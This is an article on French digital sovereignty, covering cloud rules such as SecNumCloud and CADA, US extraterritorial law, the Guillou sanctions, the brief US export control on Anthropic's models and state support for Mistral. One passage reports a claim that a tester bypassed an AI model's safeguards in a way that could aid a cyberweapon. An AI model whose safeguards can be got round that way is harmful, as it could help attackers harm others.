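# French digital sovereignty and the pursuit of strategic autonomy in AI

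## What France means by digital sovereignty, and the case for it

Digital sovereignty, in French *souveraineté numérique*, is the capacity to develop, use and control digital technology so that final decisions stay with the state or organisation concerned. Since the 2010s it has grown from a theme of parliamentary reports into an aim of French policy. It covers the data centres and cloud services that public bodies and companies use to run their software, the data they hold and, since about 2018, artificial intelligence. Its supporters want France and Europe to control enough of these resources that no foreign government or company can coerce them. They are concerned mainly about the United States, an ally whose companies supply most of the technology, and then about China.

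The idea comes from defence, where French planners use "strategic autonomy" to mean the ability to act alone when necessary, without refusing allies. Their model is the nuclear force that General de Gaulle built after he returned to power in 1958. The idea had reached computing by 1966, when de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry, after the US government had held up the sale of American supercomputers to the French nuclear programme.

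People applied this vocabulary to the internet much later. In 2013 the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly asked, in the title of a report, whether the European Union was a colony of the digital world. Later that year Edward Snowden disclosed how extensively American intelligence used data from American internet companies. In 2019 a Senate inquiry asked how France could keep an autonomous capacity to judge, decide and act, wording close to that of defence planners. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*, the Ecologist deputy Chatelain (2026), rapporteur of the National Assembly's own inquiry, takes that question as the inquiry's starting point.

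### The Villani report of 2018

Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, applied this thinking to AI at the request of the prime minister, Édouard Philippe. *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018) argues that because digital value chains cross borders, the countries that lead in AI will control the systems it transforms and capture much of their value. The United States and China were far ahead in investment. Villani wrote that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects, a word he credited to Morin-Desailly's report. He cited the education ministry's agreement with Microsoft, the internal security service (DGSI)'s use of software from the American company Palantir, and the researchers who left state laboratories every week for private and often foreign employers. He concluded that market forces alone could not guarantee political independence.

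Because a few very large operators held most data, Villani wanted the state to treat it as a common good. The state would encourage companies to pool their data, act as the trusted third party between them, and in some cases force them to open data of public interest. It would also take a firm position on data transfers outside the European Union. French public bodies spent close to €70 billion a year on purchasing, and Villani wanted more of that to go to innovation and to European industry. He proposed concentrating on four sectors: health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. Each served the public interest, offered France a possible advantage and needed the state to organise it. Each would have a shared platform of data, software and computing power. He thought France was too small to do any of this alone, but he did not want to create a "European Google".

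Villani's introduction describes gradual losses of value, talent and influence. The fear of a sudden cut-off became prominent after Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025. Some of the dependence Villani named continued beyond that date. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, told the Assembly only in June 2026 that the government was replacing Palantir at the DGSI with a French company, ChapsVision, in reply to the deputy Albertini (*Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*).

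### The Franco-German definition

The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), dated 17 June, gives the fullest official definition. It defines digital sovereignty as the ability to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies, including hardware, so that the EU, a state, an administration or a private organisation keeps "final decision-making authority" over its own activities. The defensive half of the definition covers protecting against external coercion by legal or technical means, safeguarding strategic assets and protecting sensitive data. The proactive half covers the capacity to decide independently, which France and Germany expect to come from research, education and stronger European suppliers. The paper then divides digital sovereignty into six dimensions.

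| Dimension | What it asks | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | The EU, its members and users can impose their own conditions | The provider's top holding company has its seat in the EU or, in some cases, in a trusted partner state |
| Design and use | Industry, researchers and users master the technology | A scientific base able to lead in AI, chips or quantum computing |
| Economic value | Digital products create value and skilled jobs in Europe | Core research and critical support functions in the EU |
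| Data protection | The most sensitive data stay safe from attack and from foreign law | Mandatory privacy-enhancing technologies |
| Substitutability and interoperability | Users can change provider at reasonable cost and speed | Open standards, exit plans, several suppliers |
| Infrastructure resilience | Critical systems run under domestic control | Sovereign data centres and diversified supplies of components |

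A buyer weighs these dimensions according to risk, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This makes the framework usable for both ordinary office tools and hospital records. It also means that a service with many European engineers could score well while remaining subject to orders from abroad, unless the buyer decides that nothing can offset that weakness. The paper is not binding, does not require states to spend money, and excludes defence and national security, where the French idea began.

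France and Germany do not equate digital sovereignty with self-sufficiency, though public debate often does. They expressly reject "protectionism and isolationism" and ask for partnerships with trusted countries. Under their criterion of substitutability, the ability to replace a supplier, a government with three competing foreign suppliers and a tested exit plan may be better placed than one tied to a single domestic supplier.

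Storing data in Europe does not put it beyond the reach of American law, which applies to American companies wherever their servers are. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, says that hosting in France might give France some leverage in negotiations but would not stop the US government from switching off an American service.

Legal immunity from foreign orders is a main purpose of SecNumCloud, the qualification that the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gives to certain cloud services. But a European company that American courts cannot give orders to may still depend on updates to American software, so immunity does not secure continuity of service. Service can also fail with no government involved. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike grounded aircraft and made hospitals cancel operations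 around the world. Conversely, an operator may hand data to a foreign agency while its service runs without interruption.

### The argument and its first premise

The doctrine's supporters seldom set their reasoning out in order, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Critical functions of the state and the economy run on foreign technology.
2. Foreign governments can reach the data in that technology, or stop it working.
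3. Allies may use this power, as well as adversaries.
4. Markets alone will not supply an alternative.
5. The state must therefore build one or buy one.

There is good evidence that French public administrations depend on foreign software, though the dependence is uneven. Chatelain found that American companies account for nearly 80 per cent of purchases from the administrations' fifty largest software suppliers. Public spending on non-European software is €1.5 billion a year. Yet ministries mostly host their own data and rely mainly on French suppliers for the specialised applications each needs. They depend on American companies for the software that these applications run on or alongside: Microsoft's operating systems and office software, Oracle's databases, and VMware's tools for running many virtual machines on one server.

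Participants in the French debate rely mostly on three recent cases to support the claims about what foreign governments can do and what allies will do.

### The CLOUD Act and Microsoft's testimony

The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, is the standard example of an extraterritorial law, one that applies to data or services a company holds abroad. In a criminal investigation, American authorities with a warrant or a judge's authorisation can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data wherever it stores them. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government monitor the electronic communications of foreigners outside the United States for intelligence purposes and compel service providers to help. A special court reviews the programme each year but does not examine individual targets.

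On 10 June 2025 (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025), a French Senate inquiry into public procurement heard Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give foreign authorities its data on French citizens without French agreement. He replied under oath, "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" ("No, I cannot guarantee it").

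The sentence became famous, and it settles the legal question, but it is not evidence that any transfer took place. Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, told Chatelain's inquiry in May 2026 that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, and had disclosed the data of one European company in three years. Microsoft's transparency reports are roughly consistent with this. In the second half of 2025 it received 5,587 American requests about users and disclosed something in 75 per cent of cases, mostly metadata such as senders and recipients. Three warrants led it to hand over business content stored outside the United States, and one of those businesses was European. It had also reported one European case in the previous half-year, which is hard to reconcile with de Bilbao's count unless both cases concern the same company.

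Chatelain objects that such assurances leave out metadata and private individuals, and she is right that intelligence requests are the larger gap. American law allows companies to report these requests only in broad ranges. Microsoft reported receiving between 0 and 499 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025, affecting at least 33,500 accounts worldwide, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those accounts belonged to Europeans. Known uses of the American power to demand data are rare against European companies, but the public cannot check how the intelligence services use it.

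The cloud companies answer that encryption prevents them from accessing customers' data. But Vincent Strubel, who heads ANSSI, told the inquiry that a cloud needs access to the decryption key whenever it processes the data. He considers "confidential computing", which isolates the processing even from the provider's administrators, not yet reliable or general enough to remove the need to trust the provider.

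### The sanctions on Nicolas Guillou

Nicolas Guillou is a French judge at the International Criminal Court. On 20 August 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on him for authorising arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant. The sanctions forbid American persons and companies, including their foreign subsidiaries, to supply him with goods or services, and he cannot challenge them in court.

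Guillou described the result to Chatelain's inquiry in April 2026. Booking and Expedia cancelled his hotel reservations. Google confirmed that he could no longer open a Gmail account. He lost his bank card because nearly all French cards carry the Visa or Mastercard brand next to the domestic network's, and no bank offered him a card without Visa or Mastercard. He kept his bank account, but a Slovenian colleague, Beti Hohler, lost hers.

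This is the clearest evidence that an ally will use its hold on everyday services to punish a European official for his work. But some of the harm came from Europeans. Guillou says two insurers in France, AXA and MSH International, stopped reimbursing his medical costs, although he was treated in Europe, nobody paid in dollars and no party was American. No American court has confirmed that the sanctions cover transactions in euros. European companies comply anyway because they fear for their American business. In 2014, BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in penalties for dollar transactions that breached US embargoes.

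A French cloud or a French AI model would not have helped Guillou with his insurers. The remedy closest to his case is a 1996 European "blocking" regulation that forbids European companies to obey listed foreign sanctions. France, Belgium and Slovenia want the European Commission to apply it here. Other member states fear American retaliation, and the Commission has so far declined. Guillou plays down the prospect of millions losing their connection at once. He worries more about prosecutors, members of parliament and competition officials who might hold back from a decision because they have seen what happened to him.

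### The model withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so within hours it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most capable models, from everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls ended on 30 June and access returned on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Mythos 5 was at first open only to selected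 American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting.

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He found the legal basis plausible but uncertain, since using a model remotely may not count as an export. The two sides also disputed the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor weaknesses that the government already knew about and that other public models shared.

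OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers, then cleared a wide release in July after further testing. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the outcome as an emerging system of de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only.

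In *Accès à Fable 5*, the government-side deputy Midy asked what the French would say if their nuclear deterrent or their Rafale fighters depended on a decision by Trump, and called for an effort on the scale of de Gaulle's in 1958. Lescure found the parallel apt. In his answer to Albertini the same day, he also called the order a possible case of the *arroseur arrosé*, the prankster soaked by his own hose, because it had deprived American companies of the model as well. President Macron, who was hosting the G7 summit at Evian, tried to regain access. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he explored with other leaders and the heads of AI companies how "trusted partners" might use the most advanced models. Electron Libre's *Fable 5 when reality catches up with European talk of sovereignty* criticized Europe for having plenty of plans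 and speeches but lacking the technology.

The episode shows that Washington can cut off allies' access to a leading AI model in one evening, without warning. It is weaker evidence of coercion, because the order covered every foreign national, made no demand of France or Europe, and lasted eighteen days. It is also weak evidence about ordinary software. The French AI and Digital Council wrote that the long-feared "kill switch" had now materialised, but thought a large or lasting cut-off of office software and cloud hosting unlikely. American companies would lose a great deal of money from one. Chatelain estimates that Europe provides perhaps a third of their revenue, but she doubts, reasonably, that they could refuse an order. These cases suggest that an American administration will use its power over technology against individuals and over particular products. Governments also plan for its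 use against a whole allied economy, though that has not yet happened.

### From the market's failure to the state's duty

Chatelain argues that lock-in keeps markets from filling the gap, even now that customers know the risk. A digital service gains value with each new user, and suppliers design their products to make leaving slow and expensive, so a later rival cannot win on price or quality alone. Competition authorities have fined the five largest American technology companies €17 billion since 2010, but the companies remain dominant.

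Her own figures complicate the point. She estimates that public bodies could save €1 billion a year in licence fees by moving to open-source software. If so, alternatives to much office and server software already exist but lack customers, which is a reason for the state to change what it buys more than to build new software. The most capable AI models are a harder case. The French AI and Digital Council counts only a few places in France where developers can work at the frontier, among them the start-ups Mistral and AMI Labs.

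Even if all four premises are true, building or buying is one of several possible responses. Governments can also buy from more suppliers, protect companies by law, as the blocking regulation would, or negotiate guaranteed access, as Macron tried to do. The French camp is divided over which of these to choose.

### Champions, managers and commoners

Midy and Lescure support the national-champion view, which holds that sovereignty requires French or European companies strong enough to compete with the leading firms, and that the state should finance them and bring them customers. Lescure told Midy that France already had a champion that others envied and that the government must support its growth.

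More cautious advocates want to manage dependence because they do not expect to end it. Two tools from 2026, the observatory of digital sovereignty and the digital resilience index, follow this approach. They measure where a country or an organisation is exposed so that it can decide which exposures to reduce. France and Germany offer their six dimensions as a voluntary guide for the same purpose. On this view, American technology is acceptable if the user knows the risk and has a way to stop using it.

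Chatelain wants digital commons: software, data and standards that a community shares and maintains and no single firm owns. She proposes a foundation, France Libre Open Source, to maintain the code on which public services rely, funded by two public financial institutions, the Caisse des dépôts and Bpifrance. She also wants France to pay into a European fund for basic open-source components, on a German model. To show that this is feasible, she cites working alternatives that the gendarmerie, the tax administration and the town of Échirolles, near Grenoble, have built from open-source software. She argues against national champions by quoting Henri Verdier, a former French ambassador for digital affairs: "Il ne suffit pas de changer la nationalité du tyran" ("It is not enough to change the tyrant's nationality"). A French monopoly could raise prices and trap its users just as an American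 one does.

The disagreement is partly about money. Chatelain says technology companies received unconditional support over the past decade, in the hope that billion-euro start-ups would solve every problem. She believes public capital should pay for things everyone can use. On AI, Midy wants France to pursue the most powerful models as it once pursued the atomic bomb, while Chatelain calls it a serious political error to promote AI without addressing its energy use and the secrecy around its training data.

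Each version of sovereignty would have helped with a different part of the recent trouble. If France had had a model as good as Fable 5, 12 June would have been only an inconvenience. Open-source office software would let a ministry keep working during a dispute with Microsoft, and the International Criminal Court is moving to openDesk, a German suite of this kind. But open-source development has not yet produced a substitute for Mythos 5. An index can show a hospital that it has no second supplier, but someone must still pay for one.

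## Control of the cloud, in France and in European law

The strictest French rules on digital sovereignty apply to sensitive state data in the cloud, meaning on computers that an organisation rents over a network. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, sorts cloud services into three types. An infrastructure service provides virtual machines and storage, and the customer installs everything else. A platform service adds tools for building and running applications. An application service provides finished software, such as email or a word processor. ANSSI qualifies each service separately, so a company can sell an unqualified AI service that runs on its own qualified infrastructure.

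### From a circular to a law

In a circular of 5 July 2021, known as "Cloud au centre" ("cloud at the centre"), the prime minister told administrations to use the cloud for every new digital project. Systems that handled sensitive data, such as citizens' personal data or companies' economic data, had to run on either one of the state's own clouds, which the tax administration and the interior ministry run, or a commercial service with the SecNumCloud qualification.

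A second circular, of 31 May 2023, limited the obligation to data that are particularly sensitive and whose breach could harm public order, public safety, people's health or lives, or intellectual property. Parliament wrote both conditions into article 31 of the SREN law of 21 May 2024. For such data, the article requires ministries, state agencies and some public consortia to use a cloud that prevents non-EU authorities from gaining access unless European or national law authorises it.

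The government was supposed to issue the implementing decree within six months but took almost two years, until 14 April 2026. A ministerial order imposing the SecNumCloud framework on sensitive state data followed in late August (Boero, 2026, *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud*). Administrations that had begun moving to a cloud before the decree can ask for an exemption. It lasts up to eighteen months if an acceptable service exists in France. If none exists, it lasts a year and the minister can renew it until one does, so the lack of an acceptable service in France is a lawful reason to stay with an American supplier.

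### What SecNumCloud requires

Version 3.2 of SecNumCloud, dated March 2022, contains more than 1,200 requirements, from encryption and physical security to the handling of incidents. The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU, administer the service from there and vet its staff. Chatelain sets out the further conditions that are meant to put the provider beyond the reach of extraterritorial law:

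- The provider has its head office in the EU.
- No single shareholder from outside the EU holds more than 24 per cent of the capital, and all such shareholders together hold no more than 39 per cent.
- These shareholders have no veto and cannot appoint a majority of the board.
- The provider can run the service with its own skills, without outside help.
- Subcontractors from outside the EU have no technical means of reaching customers' data.

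The ownership caps matter because American law reaches a foreign subsidiary through its American parent, and a minority shareholder without a veto cannot make the company obey an order from American authorities.

ANSSI inspects the provider on site, grants the qualification for at most three years and checks it annually. In June 2026, ten operators held it for seventeen services. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud* (2026) reported two more services on 1 September, a public cloud from OVHcloud and the infrastructure service of Numspot, a smaller French company. Free Pro, a subsidiary of the telecoms group Iliad, announced the qualification of its private cloud on 1 December. The process had taken more than two years, according to Boero's *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* (2026).

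Strubel, ANSSI's head, told the inquiry that the qualification does not protect data from the cloud operator, which protects the data from everyone else. The qualification also does not guarantee that the operator will keep receiving updates to the software it uses.

### Bleu and S3NS

The second gap matters most for the "trusted cloud" (*cloud de confiance*), the French policy of 2021 that allows American cloud software if a European-controlled company operates it under SecNumCloud rules. Two ventures follow this model. S3NS, which the defence company Thales runs with Google's technology, obtained SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025. In July, Chatelain reported that Bleu, which belongs to Orange and Capgemini and uses Microsoft's technology, was still aiming for it during 2026. *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reports that Bleu became generally available in October with several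 dozen services and planned to have about a hundred by the end of the year. ANSSI decides on the qualification separately from this commercial launch.

If Washington banned the export of updates, S3NS and Bleu would keep running at first, but witnesses disagreed about how long they would stay safe. Damien Lucas, head of the French cloud company Scaleway, had heard that some such ventures expected to last a year. He doubted this because Scaleway makes 72 updates a day. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, thought that serious risk would take "semesters" to build up, because an attacker must get through several layers of defence. Strubel, who unlike Lucas and Limantour has no commercial interest in the question, confirmed that daily updates are normal for any complex cloud. He said that researchers publish about 50,000 software flaws a year and that attackers exploit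 a third of them on the day of publication. His figures support Lucas's view, although they do not show how long any particular service would last.

### What administrations host and buy

Ministries mostly do their own hosting, and practice in this area is fairly close to the doctrine. European suppliers received 99 per cent of what central administrations spent on commercial cloud services in 2025, according to the state's digital directorate, DINUM. Providers with the SecNumCloud qualification received about half of the central administrations' orders under the main public contract. The European share falls to 89 per cent when state agencies are included, and it is 70 per cent for all public buyers under that contract.

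These figures exclude application services, where American companies dominate. In February 2026 only three suppliers of such services had the qualification. An exemption lets the justice, culture and social affairs ministries keep Office 365 on Microsoft's cloud, with data that meet both parts of the legal test. The employment agency, France Travail, spent 83 per cent of its cloud budget with three American suppliers in 2025. The family benefits fund, Cnaf, spent nearly 98 per cent with American suppliers.

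The national audit court, the Cour des comptes, examined one such choice in an October 2025 report on the state's civilian computer systems. The education ministry had received two bids for a new staff management system. It rejected the only one with the SecNumCloud qualification, without analysing it, because the price exceeded the budget. It then chose the American company Salesforce, against the advice of both ANSSI and the data protection authority, CNIL. The court concluded that the ministry had put better staff management ahead of the sovereignty rules, perhaps because the risk those rules address seemed less tangible. The narrower circular of 2023 later made the choice lawful.

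The state bodies, benefit funds and Paris hospitals that answered Chatelain's questionnaire spent €115 million on Microsoft products, €34 million on VMware and €23 million on Oracle in 2025, counting only software on their own machines. Only the gendarmerie largely avoids Microsoft products. The education ministry said it could not replace its Oracle databases within three years because many of its applications depend on them.

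This dependence already costs money, even without an order from Washington. After the American chip company Broadcom bought VMware, the medical research institute Inserm saw its prices suddenly rise by 50 to 60 per cent. It estimated that leaving VMware would take 1,000 days of work, and it paid the higher price. One university hospital received a quote 800 per cent above its previous price for the same service.

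Before the inquiry, nobody had added up public spending on American software. Ugap, the largest public purchasing body, first reported that 55.5 per cent of its software sales were French or European, but it had misclassified some sales, counting VMware as French. After Ugap corrected the classification of its fifty largest suppliers by hand, the American companies among them accounted for €609 million of its sales in 2025. Ugap handles roughly 40 per cent of public software purchases, so Chatelain divided €609 million by 0.4 to reach her estimate of €1.5 billion a year.

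She calculated the replaceable part in the same way, scaling up the €423 million spent through Ugap on Microsoft, Oracle, VMware and IBM products to €1.06 billion. Both estimates assume that public bodies buy the same mix of software elsewhere as they do through Ugap. The first is probably too low, since it omits American suppliers outside the top fifty. The second includes any licence with an open-source alternative, even a partial one, and does not subtract the cost of migration or extra staff. Chatelain acknowledges this and asks the government for a full calculation. She nonetheless calls the billion replaceable "today" in her heading, which is hard to reconcile with the education ministry's answer about Oracle. The figure is better read as the yearly spending that open-source software could compete for than as an immediately available saving.

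### The health data platform leaves Microsoft

A law of July 2019 created the Health Data Hub, now the Plateforme des données de santé, to give researchers access to records in the national health data system. Villani's report had proposed such a platform. The health ministry hosted it on Microsoft's Azure cloud, saying that no other supplier offered all the necessary functions, graphics processors and security certificates. The ministry could also buy Microsoft's services immediately through Ugap, without a new tender.

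Later investigations undermined this reasoning. A Senate inquiry found that the ministry's market study had consisted of unprepared telephone calls. Santéos, a French service, met the security and performance requirements but would have taken five to eight months longer to deploy. The Cour des comptes named another candidate, the secure data centre CASD, which had worked with sensitive data since 2014. CASD received its health-hosting certificate a few months after the ministry signed with Microsoft. Capgemini helped define the platform's functions while it was a Microsoft partner and managed Ugap's list of cloud services. Capgemini's head told Chatelain's inquiry that clients always make the decisions.

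In April 2020 CNIL found that the contract allowed Microsoft to transfer data to the United States, and recommended a host subject only to European law. That October the highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, held that nobody could entirely rule out Microsoft having to comply with an American intelligence request. The ministry had chosen Microsoft for speed, but years of delay followed. CNIL's position kept the main national database from moving to the platform, so the health insurance fund had to go on extracting data for each research project itself, and a backlog built up.

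Parliament named the platform in the SREN law. The government still planned to copy the main database onto Oracle technology as an intermediate step, and opened a tender for this in July 2025. DINUM objected that a direct move to a permanent French host would take about as long and cost less. On 6 February 2026 the health minister, Stéphanie Rist, cancelled the tender and ordered the direct move.

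Eight suppliers bid, but none met all of the platform's 350 requirements, some of which concerned what would happen if a non-European supplier withdrew its support. The platform chose Scaleway and judged that it could work around the missing functions. The platform's director, Hela Ghariani, described Scaleway's offer as among the cheapest. She expected the infrastructure for the main database to be ready at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, subject to a security audit and CNIL's authorisation. About 250 projects still run on Azure. The Azure contract was due to end in October 2026, but the platform expected to extend it by twelve to eighteen months and pay for two systems at once.

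The case supports the doctrine's claim that public buyers can create a market for European services. It also partly supports the buyers' old excuse, since Ghariani says important functions, including encryption key management, appeared in the French offers only between 2023 and 2026.

### From Gaia-X to the Berlin summit

France has tried three times to take its approach to the European level. In 2020 it launched Gaia-X with Germany, a project to link European cloud providers through common standards so that customers could combine their services and switch between them. The American hyperscalers joined, and Scaleway left in 2021 in protest at their influence. Gaia-X produced standards and labels, but it was never designed to supply a European cloud.

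The next attempt concerned EUCS, a cybersecurity certificate for cloud services that the EU's cybersecurity agency began drafting in 2020. France wanted the highest level to require a European head office and immunity from foreign law, as SecNumCloud does. Italy and Spain supported this, but other governments, including those of the Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden, opposed it, as did American cloud companies and their trade associations. The opponents argued that a cybersecurity certificate should not depend on the supplier's nationality. A March 2024 draft dropped the immunity rules and required providers only to disclose where they kept data and which laws applied to them.

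President Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, revived the question at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Macron argued for a European preference in public purchasing, and the two governments set up a task force to decide what counts as a sovereign service. Their joint definition followed in June 2026, after the European Commission had proposed a law.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

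The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026 to address Europe's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers. The Commission treats these problems as successive stages of one value chain, because cloud services run in data centres. Mario Draghi had recommended such an act in his 2024 report on European competitiveness.

The part on autonomy would bind public bodies in the member states and the EU's own institutions, but not private buyers. They would assess the risks of their cloud services and buy at one of four "Union assurance levels". Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written with Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future, explains what the first three would mean in practice:

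- Level 1 would cover about 70 per cent of public-sector activities.
- Level 2 would still admit "sovereign cloud" arrangements that involve American hyperscalers.
- Level 3 would generally exclude providers under non-EU control, unless the Commission recognised their country as an "associated third country".

Level 4 is the highest. France wanted a single strict standard in EUCS; under CADA the standard would vary with the use.

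Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree before CADA becomes law. The European Parliament's research service still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. A week earlier, members of Parliament had said the act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026).

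The Commission presents CADA as a way to reduce overreliance on certain providers. Irion and Warso think it more likely to preserve the status quo. A public body could assess a service for a higher level only if the service contributed to "the preservation of public order", and most services would not qualify. They fear that the levels could then prevent an authority from demanding stricter protection for an ordinary service. They propose dropping the public-order threshold, making several suppliers the default and putting open source first.

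French experience gives some support to both sides. The hyperscalers' share of orders under Ugap's cloud contract fell from 45 per cent in 2022 to 25 per cent in 2025. The heads of OVHcloud and Outscale, another French provider, credit the SecNumCloud obligation for moving public orders towards French suppliers. So purchasing rules can shift demand, as the Commission hopes. But the French rules did so because they excluded American control for a defined class of data, and CADA would do that only from level 3 upwards. If 70 per cent of activities stay at level 1, Irion and Warso are probably right about most public cloud use. Their criticism does not apply to the Commission's plans for more data centres, and level 3 could still make a real difference in countries with no equivalent of SecNumCloud.

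### One hospital, three clouds

Suppose a French public hospital wants an AI assistant that reads patients' notes and drafts letters. The assistant's host will need HDS, the French certificate for health data, but HDS does not require immunity from foreign law. The table compares three ways of running the assistant.

| Set-up | Who can read the data | Who can stop the service | Who can stop the updates | SecNumCloud |
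|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) An American cloud in Paris | The provider during processing, and US authorities through an order to it | The provider or the US government | The provider or the US government | Fails on ownership |
| (b) American software that a French firm operates | The French operator | The French operator | The American supplier or the US government | Can pass, as S3NS did |
| (c) A Mistral model on Numspot | Numspot, and Mistral if the contract gives it access | Numspot, or Mistral by ending the licence | Mistral for the model, Numspot for the platform, foreign makers for the chips' software | Infrastructure qualified; AI service in progress |

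In case (a), the Paris address satisfies the location rule but changes little else. Amazon has gone further than most, with a separate European cloud run by staff in Europe and a promise of twelve months' notice before it ends any service. Chatelain points out that a presidential order could override such a clause. Using a French model would not solve the problem either. Microsoft and Mistral announced a "sovereign" AI offer on Azure in July 2026, but Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, reported that it did not meet the French definition. Under CADA, American control would generally keep case (a) below level 3.

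Case (b) removes the American company's access to patients' notes and its ability to switch the service off directly. The hospital must also check where the AI model runs. If the assistant sends its questions to a model on American servers, those questions lose this protection, and the supplier could withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. If the French operator holds a copy, the assistant would keep working but gradually fall behind on security fixes. French ownership would help this set-up reach level 3 of CADA, but the assessment would also consider its dependence on American software.

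Case (c) comes closest to the doctrine. Numspot (2026) says it belongs to four French shareholders, Banque des Territoires, Docaposte, Dassault Systèmes and Bouygues Telecom, and has the health-data certificate. It launched a managed service for Mistral's models on 15 September 2026, but Boero (2026) reported in *Mistral et Numspot s'allient pour une intelligence artificielle* that the two companies were only then starting the SecNumCloud process for it. A hospital that insists on full SecNumCloud qualification would have to wait, or arrange something like the state's own trial. A DINUM agreement (2025) provided for tests of Mistral's proprietary models until June 2026 on dedicated SecNumCloud infrastructure from Outscale.

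The law might not require the hospital to choose any of these. DINUM told the inquiry that the "Cloud au centre" circular was not meant to cover public hospitals, although harm to health is one of the dangers listed in the French test. Under CADA, the required level would depend on whether drafting a patient's letter helps to preserve public order. Even in case (c), the assistant would need chips that Europe does not make, and CADA's sovereignty assessment does not cover this dependence because it excludes hardware.

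## Control of AI: public money, Mistral, computing power and the Paris summit

Purchasing rules can steer a ministry towards a French AI model only if a usable one exists. France has spent public money on AI research and companies since 2018, and since 2023 it has put much of its hope in one company, Mistral AI.

### Three phases of the national strategy

President Macron announced the first phase of the national AI strategy in March 2018, after the Villani report. It was meant to cover research, data, the industries most exposed to AI, and ethics, but most of the effort went to research. The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) compares the state's plans with the money it eventually committed. The figures are approximate because the government bodies in charge had not kept rigorous accounts.

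| Area, 2018–2022 | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Support for the economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The research money paid for four-year institutes, doctoral contracts, professorships and computing capacity. Companies received less than a third of what the state had planned for them, and non-doctoral university courses received nothing.

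The government announced the second phase in November 2021 and carried out most of it from 2023. The aim was to spread AI through the economy. The state budgeted €1.1 billion, a third less than it had first announced, and moved some of the money to generative AI, which it had not foreseen before ChatGPT. Programmes started slowly, and by 30 June 2025 the state had used only 35 per cent of the budget, or about €385 million.

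The Cour des comptes judged the results of the national AI strategy good for research and start-ups but poor for almost everyone else. France rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. It had one developer of generative models at the start of 2023 and about ten soon afterwards. But the court found that companies had received very little help adopting AI, and that education and public administration were behind. About a third of Villani's recommendations had largely not been carried out. The strategy's contribution to the successes is hard to measure, since Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta.

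Macron opened the third phase at the Paris summit in February 2025. It again aimed to get companies to use AI, which the second phase had not achieved. In June 2026 the government announced a further €655 million for AI, a little over a fifth of what Mistral raised three months later.

### How the state helps Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Its first model, released later that year, was open-weight, meaning anyone could download the trained parameters and run them. Mistral was therefore the kind of supplier the doctrine had lacked, a French company whose product customers could keep.

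The state has supported Mistral as a customer, promoter and investor. Besides the DINUM trial, the armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement in December 2025 that gives all the services access to Mistral's models. Before the 2025 summit, Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's assistant instead of ChatGPT. In June 2025 he shared a stage with Mensch and Jensen Huang, head of the American chip company Nvidia, and called their planned computing platform "historic", according to BusinessGhana's *What is Mistral AI*. The public bank Bpifrance took part in Mistral's 2025 funding round (Caisse des Dépôts, *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI*) and again in 2026.

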